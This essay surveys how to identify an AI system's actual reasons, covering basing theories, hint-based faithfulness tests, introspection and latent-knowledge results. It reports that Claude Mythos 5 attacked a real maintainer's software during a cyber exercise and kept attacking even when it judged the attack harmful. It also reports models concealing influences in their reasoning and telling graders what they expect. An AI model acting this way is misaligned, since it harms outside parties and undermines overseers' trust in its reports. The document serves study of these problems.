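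Marshall Swain's counterfactual account also counts reasons that would have caused the belief. He was responding to a case from Keith Lehrer, in which a lawyer's client has committed seven murders and everyone thinks he committed an eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, which indicate that the client is innocent of the eighth. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument from the evidence that shows the client didn't commit it. He sees that the argument is correct, but he wants so much for the killer to have been caught that only the cards can convince him.

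Lehrer thought that the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Swain's account allows this because, if the lawyer had believed in his client's innocence without the cards, the argument would have caused that belief. Alvin Goldman found the example unconvincing, since the cards alone determine what the lawyer believes. Joseph Tolliver raised a different problem for Swain, using the example of a student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period from it. Without the measurement, she could have inferred the length from a belief about the period, so Swain's account seems to imply that she bases her belief about the length on her belief about the period, when she actually does the reverse.

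On the dispositional account, as Bondy summarises it, someone bases P on a reason if they are disposed to revise or give up P when they lose that reason. Doctor B bases P on the high blood pressure if she would reconsider P if she learned that the readings were another patient's.

The doxastic account makes basing depend on whether the believer takes the reason to support the belief. This seems natural, because it is odd to call something my reason if I don't regard it as one. But the Stanford Encyclopedia describes a cult member, Ezekiel, whose leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Ezekiel accepts this, but it doesn't follow that he now bases all his other beliefs on his belief in God. Some philosophers therefore also require the reason to cause the belief.

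| Account | What an inspector must show about C and the laboratory value |
|---|---|
| Causal | C's representation of the value produced its confidence in P, or sustains it, by a suitable route |
| Counterfactual | It did so, or would have done so without whatever actually caused C's confidence |
| Dispositional | C tends to lower its confidence when it loses the value, for example on being told that the laboratory mixed up the samples |
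| Doxastic | C represents the value as good evidence for P; on stricter versions, the value must also cause its confidence |

Bondy mentions another kind of account, based on what people would say to defend their beliefs. This is a poor standard for C because a language model can produce a defence of almost anything.

### Causes that work in the wrong way

Causal accounts have to explain what "the right sort of way" means. The standard illustration is Alvin Plantinga's example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, in which he suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops his tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't his evidence that his leg hurts. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

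*On deviant causal chains* discusses a similar problem for actions, which Donald Davidson described. A climber is holding another man on a rope and realises that he could save himself by letting go. The thought so unnerves him that he loosens his grip. His belief and desire gave him a reason to let go and caused him to do so, but he didn't let go for that reason.

One solution is to allow only direct causes. In *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation*, McCain (2011) calls one thing a direct cause of another if changing the first could change the second while everything else relevant is held fixed. If we hold the pain in Plantinga's leg fixed, whether he saw Sylvia makes no difference to his belief about his leg, so he doesn't base that belief on seeing her.

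This is awkward when C reasons in steps. If C infers "his kidneys filter poorly" from the eGFR and then infers P from that, it bases P on the poor filtering and not on the eGFR. McCain replies that the eGFR is still C's reason for one of its reasons. Miracchi Titus and Carter, in *What the Tortoise Should Do*, think this excludes too many reasons, because the reasons for a belief often support it only through much further reasoning.

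In a neural network, whether a cause is direct also depends on the level of description. If the variables are layers of activations, only the last layer directly affects the output. McCain avoids this sort of problem by choosing variables that are mostly mental states, such as beliefs, perceptions and desires. To apply his account to C, an inspector would first have to find states at that level.

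Miracchi Titus and Carter have a more basic objection. They imagine mental "widgets", mechanisms that reliably turn one state into another without the person appreciating any connection between them. A widget can be as direct as anyone likes. We might also require the person to believe that the reason supports the conclusion. But if this belief merely causes the conclusion, it could be part of another widget. If the person has to take the belief as a reason too, we need yet another belief, and so on without end. The paper's title refers to Lewis Carroll's story of a tortoise who traps Achilles in a regress like this.

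Miracchi Titus and Carter themselves hold that basing is a distinctive kind of mental process, the exercise of a competence, in which the believer is sensitive to how the content of the reasons bears on the conclusion. Researchers can test part of this in C by checking whether the laboratory value affects C's answer because of what it indicates about the kidneys. It is much less clear how they could test for the first-person perspective that Miracchi Titus and Carter also require.

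### Two cues that hide each other

Suppose the patient's record also has the code K7 printed at the top, which identifies the template the hospital used. In C's training data, this template happened to be common among kidney patients. But this hospital uses it for everyone, so here it is no evidence of anything. Researchers run C on four versions of the record, leaving the diabetes and the high blood pressure in all of them, and get these invented results for its confidence in P:

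| | Template code present | Template code removed |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory value present | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Laboratory value removed | 0.78 | 0.20 |

Removing the laboratory value alone lowers C's confidence by 0.02, and removing the template code alone lowers it by 0.05. Removing both lowers it by 0.60, not the 0.07 we would get by adding the two effects, because either cue is nearly enough by itself to keep C confident. A tester who removed only one cue at a time would probably conclude that neither matters much.

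We could instead start with neither cue and add them one at a time. The laboratory value raises C's confidence by 0.55 if we add it first, but by only 0.02 if we add it second, for an average of 0.285. For the template code, the figures are 0.58 and 0.05, for an average of 0.315. These averages over every order are called Shapley values, a common way to divide credit among inputs. We can tell from these values that both cues matter, but not that C needs only one of them.

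McCain discusses a woman, Sally, who has good reasons to believe something and also badly wants it to be true. Either would be enough to convince her, which philosophers call overdetermination. She would still believe it without her reasons, so a simple counterfactual test implies that her reasons don't cause her belief. McCain thinks this is wrong. He allows us to change the other causes before we test a reason, as long as that change alone would leave the belief in place.

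To apply this to C, suppose that it believes P when its confidence is above 0.7. Without the template code, its confidence is 0.75, so it still believes P. If we also remove the laboratory value, its confidence drops to 0.20 and it no longer believes P. The laboratory value is therefore a cause of the belief. It is also sufficient for the belief without the template code, as McCain requires of a good reason. So C can count as believing P on the basis of good evidence.

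However, the template code passes the same test. C's confidence is 0.78 when the record contains the code but no laboratory values. This should worry the doctors, because C may well diagnose kidney disease in other patients with diabetes and high blood pressure before anyone has tested their blood.

These four numbers also don't show how the cues combine. C might use both at once, or it might rely on the template code whenever there is one and use the laboratory value mainly as a backup. If the value is only a backup, it contributed almost nothing to this diagnosis, so a causal account would give it little or no role as a ground. Swain's account might still count it as one, since it would have produced the belief if the code had been missing. Researchers would probably have to trace the computation inside the network to find out how C uses the two cues.

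### Telling a ground from a trigger

C's confidence might rise whenever a record mentions an eGFR, whatever the number, perhaps because most of the training records that mentioned one belonged to kidney patients. Removing the eGFR would have the same effect whether C responds to the number or only to the mention, so the researchers have to change the number to one that indicates something different. They should do this with the template code removed, since the code could otherwise keep C's confidence high and hide the result.

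| Change to the record (no template code) | C's confidence if the value is a ground | C's confidence if it is a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None: eGFR of 52 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| eGFR of 95, a normal result | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| "His kidneys filter at about half the normal rate", with no mention of eGFR | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| eGFR of 52, with a note that the sample was another patient's | 0.21 | 0.73 |

The note about the sample is especially useful because it leaves the number in the record and changes only how that number bears on P. A similar test works on Plantinga's example. If he learned that the woman wasn't Sylvia, he would still believe that his leg hurt.

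*Against Coercion* (2026) claims that current language models arguably already respond to reasons to some degree. It uses a weak standard from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. An agent meets the standard if, in at least some other situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and act on that reason. C's reaction to the note would be evidence that C meets this standard. But the standard is too weak to identify C's grounds in a particular case, since a system could respond to good reasons in one case and follow the template in another.

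Passing these tests doesn't prove that C appreciates the evidence, either. A short program would also pass if it raised its estimate when the eGFR is below 60, ignored samples marked as someone else's, and had a few rules for wording. Someone who denies that the program has reasons may say the same about C.

### Whether a machine has reasons at all

Someone can believe something for a reason even if the reason is bad. *Epistemic Reasons II*, a survey of work on basing, describes Bobby, who thinks he will be reunited with an old friend because he read it in a fortune cookie. Bobby has a terrible reason for his belief, unlike Jessie, who has no reason for the beliefs that a brain lesion makes pop into her head. The template code might be C's reason, though a bad one like the fortune cookie, or it might be only a cause, like the lesion.

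Zerilli would probably choose the fortune cookie. He discusses a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because most of the wolves in its training pictures were standing in snow. He explains its decision as a belief that snow indicates a wolf, plus the observation that this picture contains snow. This explanation is enough to reject the decision as unjustified.

Zerilli argues that explanations in terms of beliefs and goals are often good enough for judging a decision, if they are short and let us predict what the system will do with new inputs. When a council bans tall buildings, the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority are more useful to residents than scans of the members' brains would be. Since we accept such explanations from people, whose brains are opaque too, he thinks we should normally accept them from machines that do the same jobs.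 The machines need only have something that plays the part of beliefs when we interpret and predict them, and he doesn't claim that they literally have beliefs.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* rejects the comparison with people. People who give a reason for a decision often hold themselves to it afterwards, so even a partly invented reason can come to guide what they do. An explanation that a separate tool produces for a network has no such effect on the network.

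Zerilli accepts that short explanations fail when many features contribute about equally, because a short list won't predict the output and a full one may be too long to follow. C has this problem with only two features. The explanation "C believes that a low eGFR indicates kidney disease" is brief and would predict many of C's answers, but it leaves out the template code. Zerilli also assumes that the systems he discusses are too simple to have deceptive motives. That was reasonable for image classifiers and risk-scoring tools, but Cooney's experiments used language models that researchers had trained to hide what they believed.

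Graff (2025) argues against Zerilli in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*. On the view that reasons are causes or dispositions, a person who acts for a reason also has a normative attitude, roughly that the reason counts in favour of the action. Graff doesn't see how a black-box model's states could provide this attitude. On the alternative view, a reason explanation interprets a decision by showing it in a good light from the decision-maker's own perspective. The explainer must then be able to say accurately why the decision-maker thought a consideration should count, and the decision-maker must have recognisable concerns. Graff concludes that explanation tools reveal causes, and that calling these "reasons" may lead people to rely on the systems too much.

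This argument is more convincing about the wolf classifier than about C, because nobody can ask the classifier why snow should count. C can answer that the eGFR measures how well the kidneys work, and it can withdraw the diagnosis if the sample turns out to be someone else's. But Graff requires the answer to be accurate, which C's fluency doesn't guarantee.

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) extends the objection to language models, arguing that they select outputs by likelihood, consistency or an external score and never evaluate "reasons as reasons", even when they write out their reasoning first. This is a version of the argument from next-word prediction and has the same gap, because the likelihood of C's words could itself depend on what the laboratory value implies about the patient.

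*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) sets a more practical standard for agency. It follows Davidson, who held that the reason for which someone acts must help to cause the action. The standard therefore requires causal evidence about what organises a model's behaviour, but it doesn't require consciousness. But none of the experimental designs the paper tested could show that a deceptive objective was the model's own, because an objective supplied from outside would explain the same behaviour. The same problem would arise if the doctors had instructed C to treat every eGFR below 60 as a sign of kidney disease. An experiment may show that the value drives C's answer, but the researchers would have to delete the instruction to learn whether C would still treat the value as evidence.

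For most medical purposes, an inspector can call something C's ground if it affects the answer in the way that evidence should, and leave open whether C has reasons in Graff's sense. A doctor who discovers that the template code influenced the answer has to deal with it whether it is a bad reason or only a cause. That question matters more if someone wants to hold C responsible for its diagnosis.

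### What an inspection must establish

An inspection of C's grounds should meet four requirements:

- Content: it must describe the ground as a claim that a doctor could understand and dispute, such as "his kidneys filter at about half the normal rate". The numbers that the bank showed Lucie in Cappelen and Dever's story would not qualify. "The record has the code K7" would be an acceptable description, even though it is no evidence of kidney disease.
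- Causal role: the ground must have contributed to this answer because of what it indicates. A correct medical explanation isn't enough. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested language models on two technical tasks, optimising compiled code and tuning the settings of a machine-learning system. When the causes of success were mostly hidden, the models' actions succeeded more often than their explanations, by 31 percentage points. When the causes were easy to observe, their explanations did better than their actions, by 30 points. Chacón Sartori therefore requires a basing relation that connects the explanation to the action.
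- Generality: the ground should have a similar effect in other cases where it has the same bearing. The researchers could use it to predict C's answers for a hundred new patients, with different eGFRs and differently worded records, before running C on them. If the predictions fail, they may have found a quirk of one record.
- Completeness about rival grounds: the inspection must list the other things that could have produced the answer and test them in combination. Two candidates require four versions of the record, but ten require 1,024, so inspectors will usually have to choose which to test and disclose what they left out. In the example, nobody varied the diabetes or the high blood pressure. They might account for the remaining confidence of 0.20, and the laboratory value might have much less effect in a patient without them.

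An inspection that reported only the low eGFR would meet the first two requirements, and perhaps the third if every new patient had taken a blood test. The doctors would still not expect C to diagnose kidney disease in a patient who hadn't taken one.

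## Asking the system for its reasons and checking the answers

The easiest way to find out why C diagnosed kidney disease is to ask it. C will almost always answer, but checking the answer takes more effort. Suppose C answers that it relied on the patient's eGFR of 52 and wouldn't have made the diagnosis otherwise. The doctors can delete the eGFR from the record, start a new conversation and ask for the diagnosis again. If C still gives it with about the same confidence, its explanation was wrong. This would happen with the record that has the code K7 at the top, because the code makes up for the missing value.

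*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of training language models to be self-consistent, defines faithful reasoning by a test. The tester writes a new prompt that changes the factors described as decisive in a model's reasoning, then checks whether the model behaves as that reasoning implied.

This test can expose a false claim about what mattered, but it is worse at exposing omissions. C might correctly say that the eGFR matters without mentioning that the template code also influenced its answer. To catch an omission, a tester has to know about something that influenced the answer, which is easiest when the tester planted it.

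### Planting a hint

Many current models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In a hint experiment, researchers slip a clue into a question and check whether this working mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a large experiment of this kind on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each test had four steps:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
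2. Ask it again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor who is an expert in chemistry believes the answer is B".
3. Keep the case only if the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The third step makes the test informative. If the model gives the hinted answer only when the hint is present, the hint very probably changed its answer, so an account of its reasoning that omits the hint is incomplete.

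Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. Models then chose A more often on the next question and gave reasons unrelated to its position. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. As Young reports, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't just for brevity. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

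Young's rates were higher, averaging 69.7% over 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. They ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and were only weakly related to model size. They also varied a good deal with the kind of hint.

| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
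| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The models' explanations mentioned hints more often when the hints involved cheating than when they involved social pressure. This is a problem for the doctors, because patients' records are full of other people's opinions. If a consultant has written "probably kidney disease" in the notes, C might give that diagnosis because of the note but cite only the test results.

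These percentages depend heavily on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Young's main method used another language model to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method searched for words such as "professor" and used judges only when it found none. For the professor hint, the rate was 53.9% with the main method and 97.3% with the second. The models had apparently mentioned the professor nearly every time, but often without presenting the professor's opinion as a reason for their answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a third label, "ambiguous", for phrases like "the answer is supposed to be C", which defer to somebody without naming a source.

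The wording of the hint probably matters too. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in the earlier one. Young suggests that the scores differ because his hints were more explicit and his judge was more lenient, and because the model may have been updated. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that faithfulness varies with where and how a cue reaches the model. None of these percentages should therefore be treated as a fixed property of a model.

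It also matters which text the doctors can see, because if the hospital's software shows only C's final answers, they will miss most of the acknowledgements C makes. A rough keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that, in a similar set of 10,506 cases, models acknowledged the hint only in their working in 55.4% of cases and nowhere in 11.8%. Young's description of this as models suppressing the acknowledgement may be too strong, since nobody had asked them to list their influences and a short answer has to leave most things out.

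On multiple-choice questions, a model may also pick the hinted option by chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model answered correctly before it saw the hint. A doctor could test C the same way by choosing healthy patients whom C diagnoses correctly, adding the template code K7 to their records, and reading C's reasoning whenever it then diagnoses kidney disease.

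### What an unmentioned hint shows

If C's reasoning leaves out the template code in those cases, its explanation is missing something that influenced C. This omission doesn't show that the rest of the explanation is false or that C was hiding anything.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A network performs a vast number of operations at once, so a few paragraphs describing them inevitably leave things out. They tested three small models, and at least 80% of the hint-influenced cases failed the usual test because the chain of thought never mentioned the hint. They then applied other tests to these failures. In one, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. If it did, the reasoning had affected the answer.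 The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of their settings, and in up to 60% in one of them.

Zaman and Srivastava also let the models try each question many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the hint was close to 90% for Google's Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for the other two models. They take this as a sign that explanations omitting the hint are incomplete, since a model that sometimes mentions the hint is evidently able to do so.

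This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that mentions a hint in only 15% of its attempts has about a 93% chance (1 − 0.85¹⁶) of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts. A doctor who reads one explanation still has an 85% chance of missing the hint. Extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was hidden in the question's formatting or in attached data, and the template code is much more like those hints than like a professor's opinion.

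Part of a hint's influence can pass through reasoning that never mentions it, as Zaman and Srivastava also found. Suppose the template code makes C describe borderline findings as worrying, from which C concludes that the patient is ill. Each step in the written reasoning contributes to the diagnosis, but C would have written different steps without the code. *Thought Branches* (2025) distinguishes this subtle, accumulating bias from a hint that produces obviously illogical reasoning. To tell them apart, the researchers restart the model from different points in its reasoning and see where the likely answer begins to shift.

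Zaman and Srivastava are right that reasoning isn't worthless just because it leaves out a hint. But an explanation that omits the template code doesn't give a doctor enough to decide whether to trust the diagnosis, even if we call it incomplete rather than unfaithful.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a model relied on everything it mentions. It might mention the professor's opinion but reach the same answer from the chemistry alone. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer, and that reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to do the task. If C can recognise typical kidney disease immediately, its written reasoning about a typical patient may have little effect on its diagnosis. If it has to calculate a drug dose in several steps, it is more likely to have used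 the steps it wrote. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) takes a cautious approach that suits both cases, treating written reasoning as more behaviour to analyse and not as a view of the mechanism.

Hint experiments can find only the influences that researchers thought to plant. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes ways to find unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, with a sensible-looking argument each time. The paper's own method, which changes the input and compares the result with the model's explanation, also found reasoning that contained no false claims but omitted important parts of the decision.

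### Whether a model can observe its own states

People also give wrong reasons without meaning to. *Telling more than we can know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and picked the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had made any difference.

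Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices and instead work out a plausible cause from general ideas about why people choose things, much as an onlooker would. Psychologists call a sincere but invented explanation like this confabulation.

C has read an enormous number of explanations by doctors, so it could also look at the record and its own diagnosis, infer what a doctor would probably have relied on, and report that. The report would often be right, because C may well rely on the same things doctors do. But another model could have guessed as much from the same text. To show that C has some access to its own states, a test has to find a fact about C that C reports more accurately than an outsider could.

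Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, designed such a test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the activations associated with a concept, added them to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. The model had to detect the injection before writing anything about the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the answer from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the models he tested, detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time with the best settings. It very rarely reported an injection when there hadn't been one.

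In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually called the word an accident. But when he also added activations for that word to the model's processing of the earlier text, it was more likely to say it had intended the word and to make up a reason. Its answer therefore seems to have depended partly on its earlier internal states, not only on the transcript. But the invented reasons suggest that a model with some access to its internal states may still explain itself inaccurately.

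Training may make models better at explaining their own computations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Belinda Li and colleagues used existing tools for studying networks to establish facts about a model's workings, such as which words in a prompt had influenced its answer. They trained models on tens of thousands of these facts and tested them on new ones. A model generally explained its own computations better than another model did, even when the other was more capable, which suggests that the advantage came partly from access to its own workings. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues found a similar advantage when models judged the strength of answers in their own activations.

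Other evidence gives reason to doubt models' reports about themselves. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald (2025) asked models which of two sentences was more grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted a very similar model's. The models therefore apparently answered from general knowledge of grammar, without special access to their own probabilities.

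A success rate of 20% also means that the model missed most of the injections, and the injections were artificial. Noticing that a concept is active is easier than knowing what activated it. C might be able to report that "kidney disease" was active while it read the record without knowing whether the template code or the eGFR had activated it. The studies so far show that some models have a limited and unreliable ability to report on their own states, but not that a model uses this ability when someone asks for its reasons. These results are from 2025 models, and newer models may do better.

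### The AI Security Institute's replay

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet, and it tried to get malicious code into a software project maintained by a real person unconnected to the exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's actions went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

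In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the maintainer a "persona", meaning a simulated character in the exercise. If that was its reason for thinking the attack acceptable, convincing it that the maintainer was real should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation, so that nobody could be harmed.

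During a long task, a model periodically replaces its full history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. From each edited summary, they let Mythos 5 carry on with the task and, separately, asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

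After about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But its conduct didn't change, and even with all 16 edits it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25 runs.

On a simple counterfactual test, the attack didn't depend on the claim that the maintainer was simulated. Evidence against the claim changed the model's verdict but not its conduct, whereas an explicit prohibition usually stopped the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task acceptably. If they are right, the model concluded that the maintainer was simulated because that allowed it to attack, which reverses the order its reasoning suggests.

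They support this by examining the arguments Mythos 5 gave when they asked whether the maintainer was real. They judged 15 kinds of argument clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, the model cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have such files. It sometimes argued that the environment must be artificial because the date was 2026, although the year really was 2026. All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also used more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

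The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The maintainer was a real person, so there were good arguments for that conclusion, and we would expect most of the bad arguments to be for the opposite one.

When the researchers repeated their question after each step of the task, Mythos 5 answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. So it may have accepted the correction at first and stopped believing it as it worked. If so, the belief that the maintainer was simulated might still have played some part in the attack, and the replay shows only that information in the summary didn't change that belief for long. This fits the earlier finding that how strongly a model believes something can depend on the reasoning it has just written.

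Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where, if asked, they answered that it would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and conduct in just three models. The newest Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack, but its restraint is hard to interpret because it also seemed more aware that someone might be testing its behaviour.

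Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only cybersecurity exercises and relied heavily on what the models wrote. But their main comparison doesn't require trusting the models' explanations, because they changed the information and watched what the models did. The doctors could test C in a similar way. They could add a note that the blood sample came from someone else, then ask one copy of C whether the diagnosis still stands while another copy goes on to write the prescription. If the first copy withdraws the diagnosis but the second still prescribes for kidney disease, C's answers about its reasons don't reliably predict what it will do.

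### Why training can't guarantee honest reports

Developers can reward only what they can check, which limits how far rewarding a model for honest reports could help them avoid these problems. Researchers use the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for the problem of training a system to report what it believes, even about things its developers can't observe. "Latent" here means hidden from the people asking.

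*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Friedl, Ward and colleagues, uses the example of an AI weather reporter to explain the problem. The AI reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. The developers can see the same measurements, so they can reward correct answers about those. They also want to know whether the sun was shining, which nobody measured. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the AI may be able to make a good guess, but the developers can't check it.

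The paper distinguishes truthful answers, which are correct, from honest ones, which give the AI's own best guess. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman and wrongly calls a player offside is honest but not truthful. More formally, if Y is whether the sun was shining, the answer y is honest when

Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | observations) for every other answer y′

where the probabilities are the AI's own.

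Suppose the developers grade answers about sunshine by making their own best guess from the measurements. The AI can then get full marks either by reporting its own best guess or by predicting what the developers will think and reporting that. The paper calls an AI that does the second an evaluation simulator. To extend the example, suppose the developers are always right in training but would misjudge a hot, overcast day.

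| | Warm, dry day in training | Hot, overcast day after training |
|---|---|---|
| AI's best guess | Sunny | Overcast |
| Developers' best guess | Sunny | Sunny |
| Honest AI answers | "Sunny" | "Overcast" |
| Evaluation simulator answers | "Sunny" | "Sunny" |

In training, both AIs give the same answers and receive the same rewards, so the feedback doesn't favour the honest one. This is essentially the proof of the main theorem. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method doesn't distinguish between systems that perform equally well in training, then the method may produce an evaluation simulator despite perfect feedback.

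A second theorem states that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an AI can learn to predict, every AI that earns the highest possible reward is dishonest. Suppose the developers had graded some hot, overcast days and always marked "sunny" as correct. An AI that learned this pattern would have to answer "sunny" against its own best guess to get full marks. Random mistakes needn't have this effect, because the AI can't predict them.

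Both results assume, for simplicity, that the AI and its developers represent the weather with the same variables, that the AI isn't wrong about what it observes, and that each question calls for a single best guess about one variable. Some of these assumptions make honesty easier than it would be in practice. For instance, if C represented disease in terms that no doctor uses, it would be hard even to say what would count as an honest answer.

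The main theorem shows only that training *may* produce an evaluation simulator, and gives no probability that it will. Actual training methods may find some solutions more easily than others, and reporting its own best guess could be simpler for a system than modelling the developers. But there is evidence that later versions of o3 increasingly sided with their grader, which is a reason not to count on training to favour best-guess reporting.

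The theorem concerns questions about the world, but the same reasoning seems to apply to questions about a system's own reasons. Doctors can judge whether C's stated reason is medically sensible, but they usually can't see whether it was C's actual reason. If they reward explanations that seem good to them, C could learn either to report its actual reasons or to give explanations that doctors find convincing, and the two would often look the same.

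The doctors can use the tests described above to make C's reasons less hidden. If they change the record and find that the template code affected the diagnosis, they can reward C for mentioning it. *Position* proposes training models on such comparisons. That should make C's explanations more accurate for the kinds of influence the tests cover, but C might still give merely plausible explanations where nobody could test them. The theorem rules out a guarantee, so the doctors would still need to check C's reports after training, but it doesn't prevent anyone from catching a false one.

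It also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the system. Two networks that behave identically in training can have different activations, and feedback based on those activations could favour the honest one. Friedl, Ward and colleagues leave this to future work. But a probe that makes mistakes is also a fallible evaluator, and a network trained to satisfy it might learn to produce the right readings without becoming more honest. If developers use one probe to train C, the doctors should check C with a method that wasn't used in the training.

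## Tracing reasons through the network's computation

If C names the eGFR as its reason for diagnosing kidney disease, its explanation may leave out the template code or be wrong altogether. The researchers could instead try to follow the computation from the patient's record to the diagnosis, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. A truth probe can show that a network's activations carry particular information. With mechanistic interpretability, researchers also try to find out where that information came from and what the network did with it.

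### Features and attribution graphs

Many of a network's units, or neurons, seem to respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to trace the network's reasons by finding out what each neuron responds to. One neuron in an image-recognition network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so not every concept can have its own neuron.

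Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, got around this by training a second network to imitate part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic offered to the public at the time. In place of neurons, this "replacement model" has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers label a feature by reading passages in which it is active. If these are mostly about Texas, they call it a "Texas" feature. Some labels describe what a feature makes the model more likely to output, such as "say a capital".

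They then draw an attribution graph for one prompt and one token of the answer:

1. Run the prompt and record which features are active.
2. Calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output.
3. Remove the features and links that contributed little.
4. Group features with related meanings by hand, so that a person can read the result.

A feature's direct contribution to another feature is its activation multiplied by the weight of the link between them. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and its link to a "Texas" feature has a weight of 0.5. "Dallas" then contributes 2. If a "state" feature contributes 0.6 and everything else contributes 0.4, the total is 3, and "Dallas" accounts for two-thirds of it.

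Part of "everything else" may be what the researchers call error nodes. The replacement model doesn't reproduce Claude's activations exactly, so the researchers add the difference back as nodes that nobody can interpret. For the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, they copy the original model's behaviour and treat it as fixed.

Since the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers change the corresponding activations in Claude itself and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

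### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. But the model might have memorised a link between "Dallas" and "Austin" from many similar sentences in its training data.

The attribution graph suggested that the model did both. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while "capital" features activated "say a capital" features. Together, the "Texas" and "say a capital" features made "Austin" more likely. The "Dallas" features also activated "say Austin" features directly, without going through "Texas."

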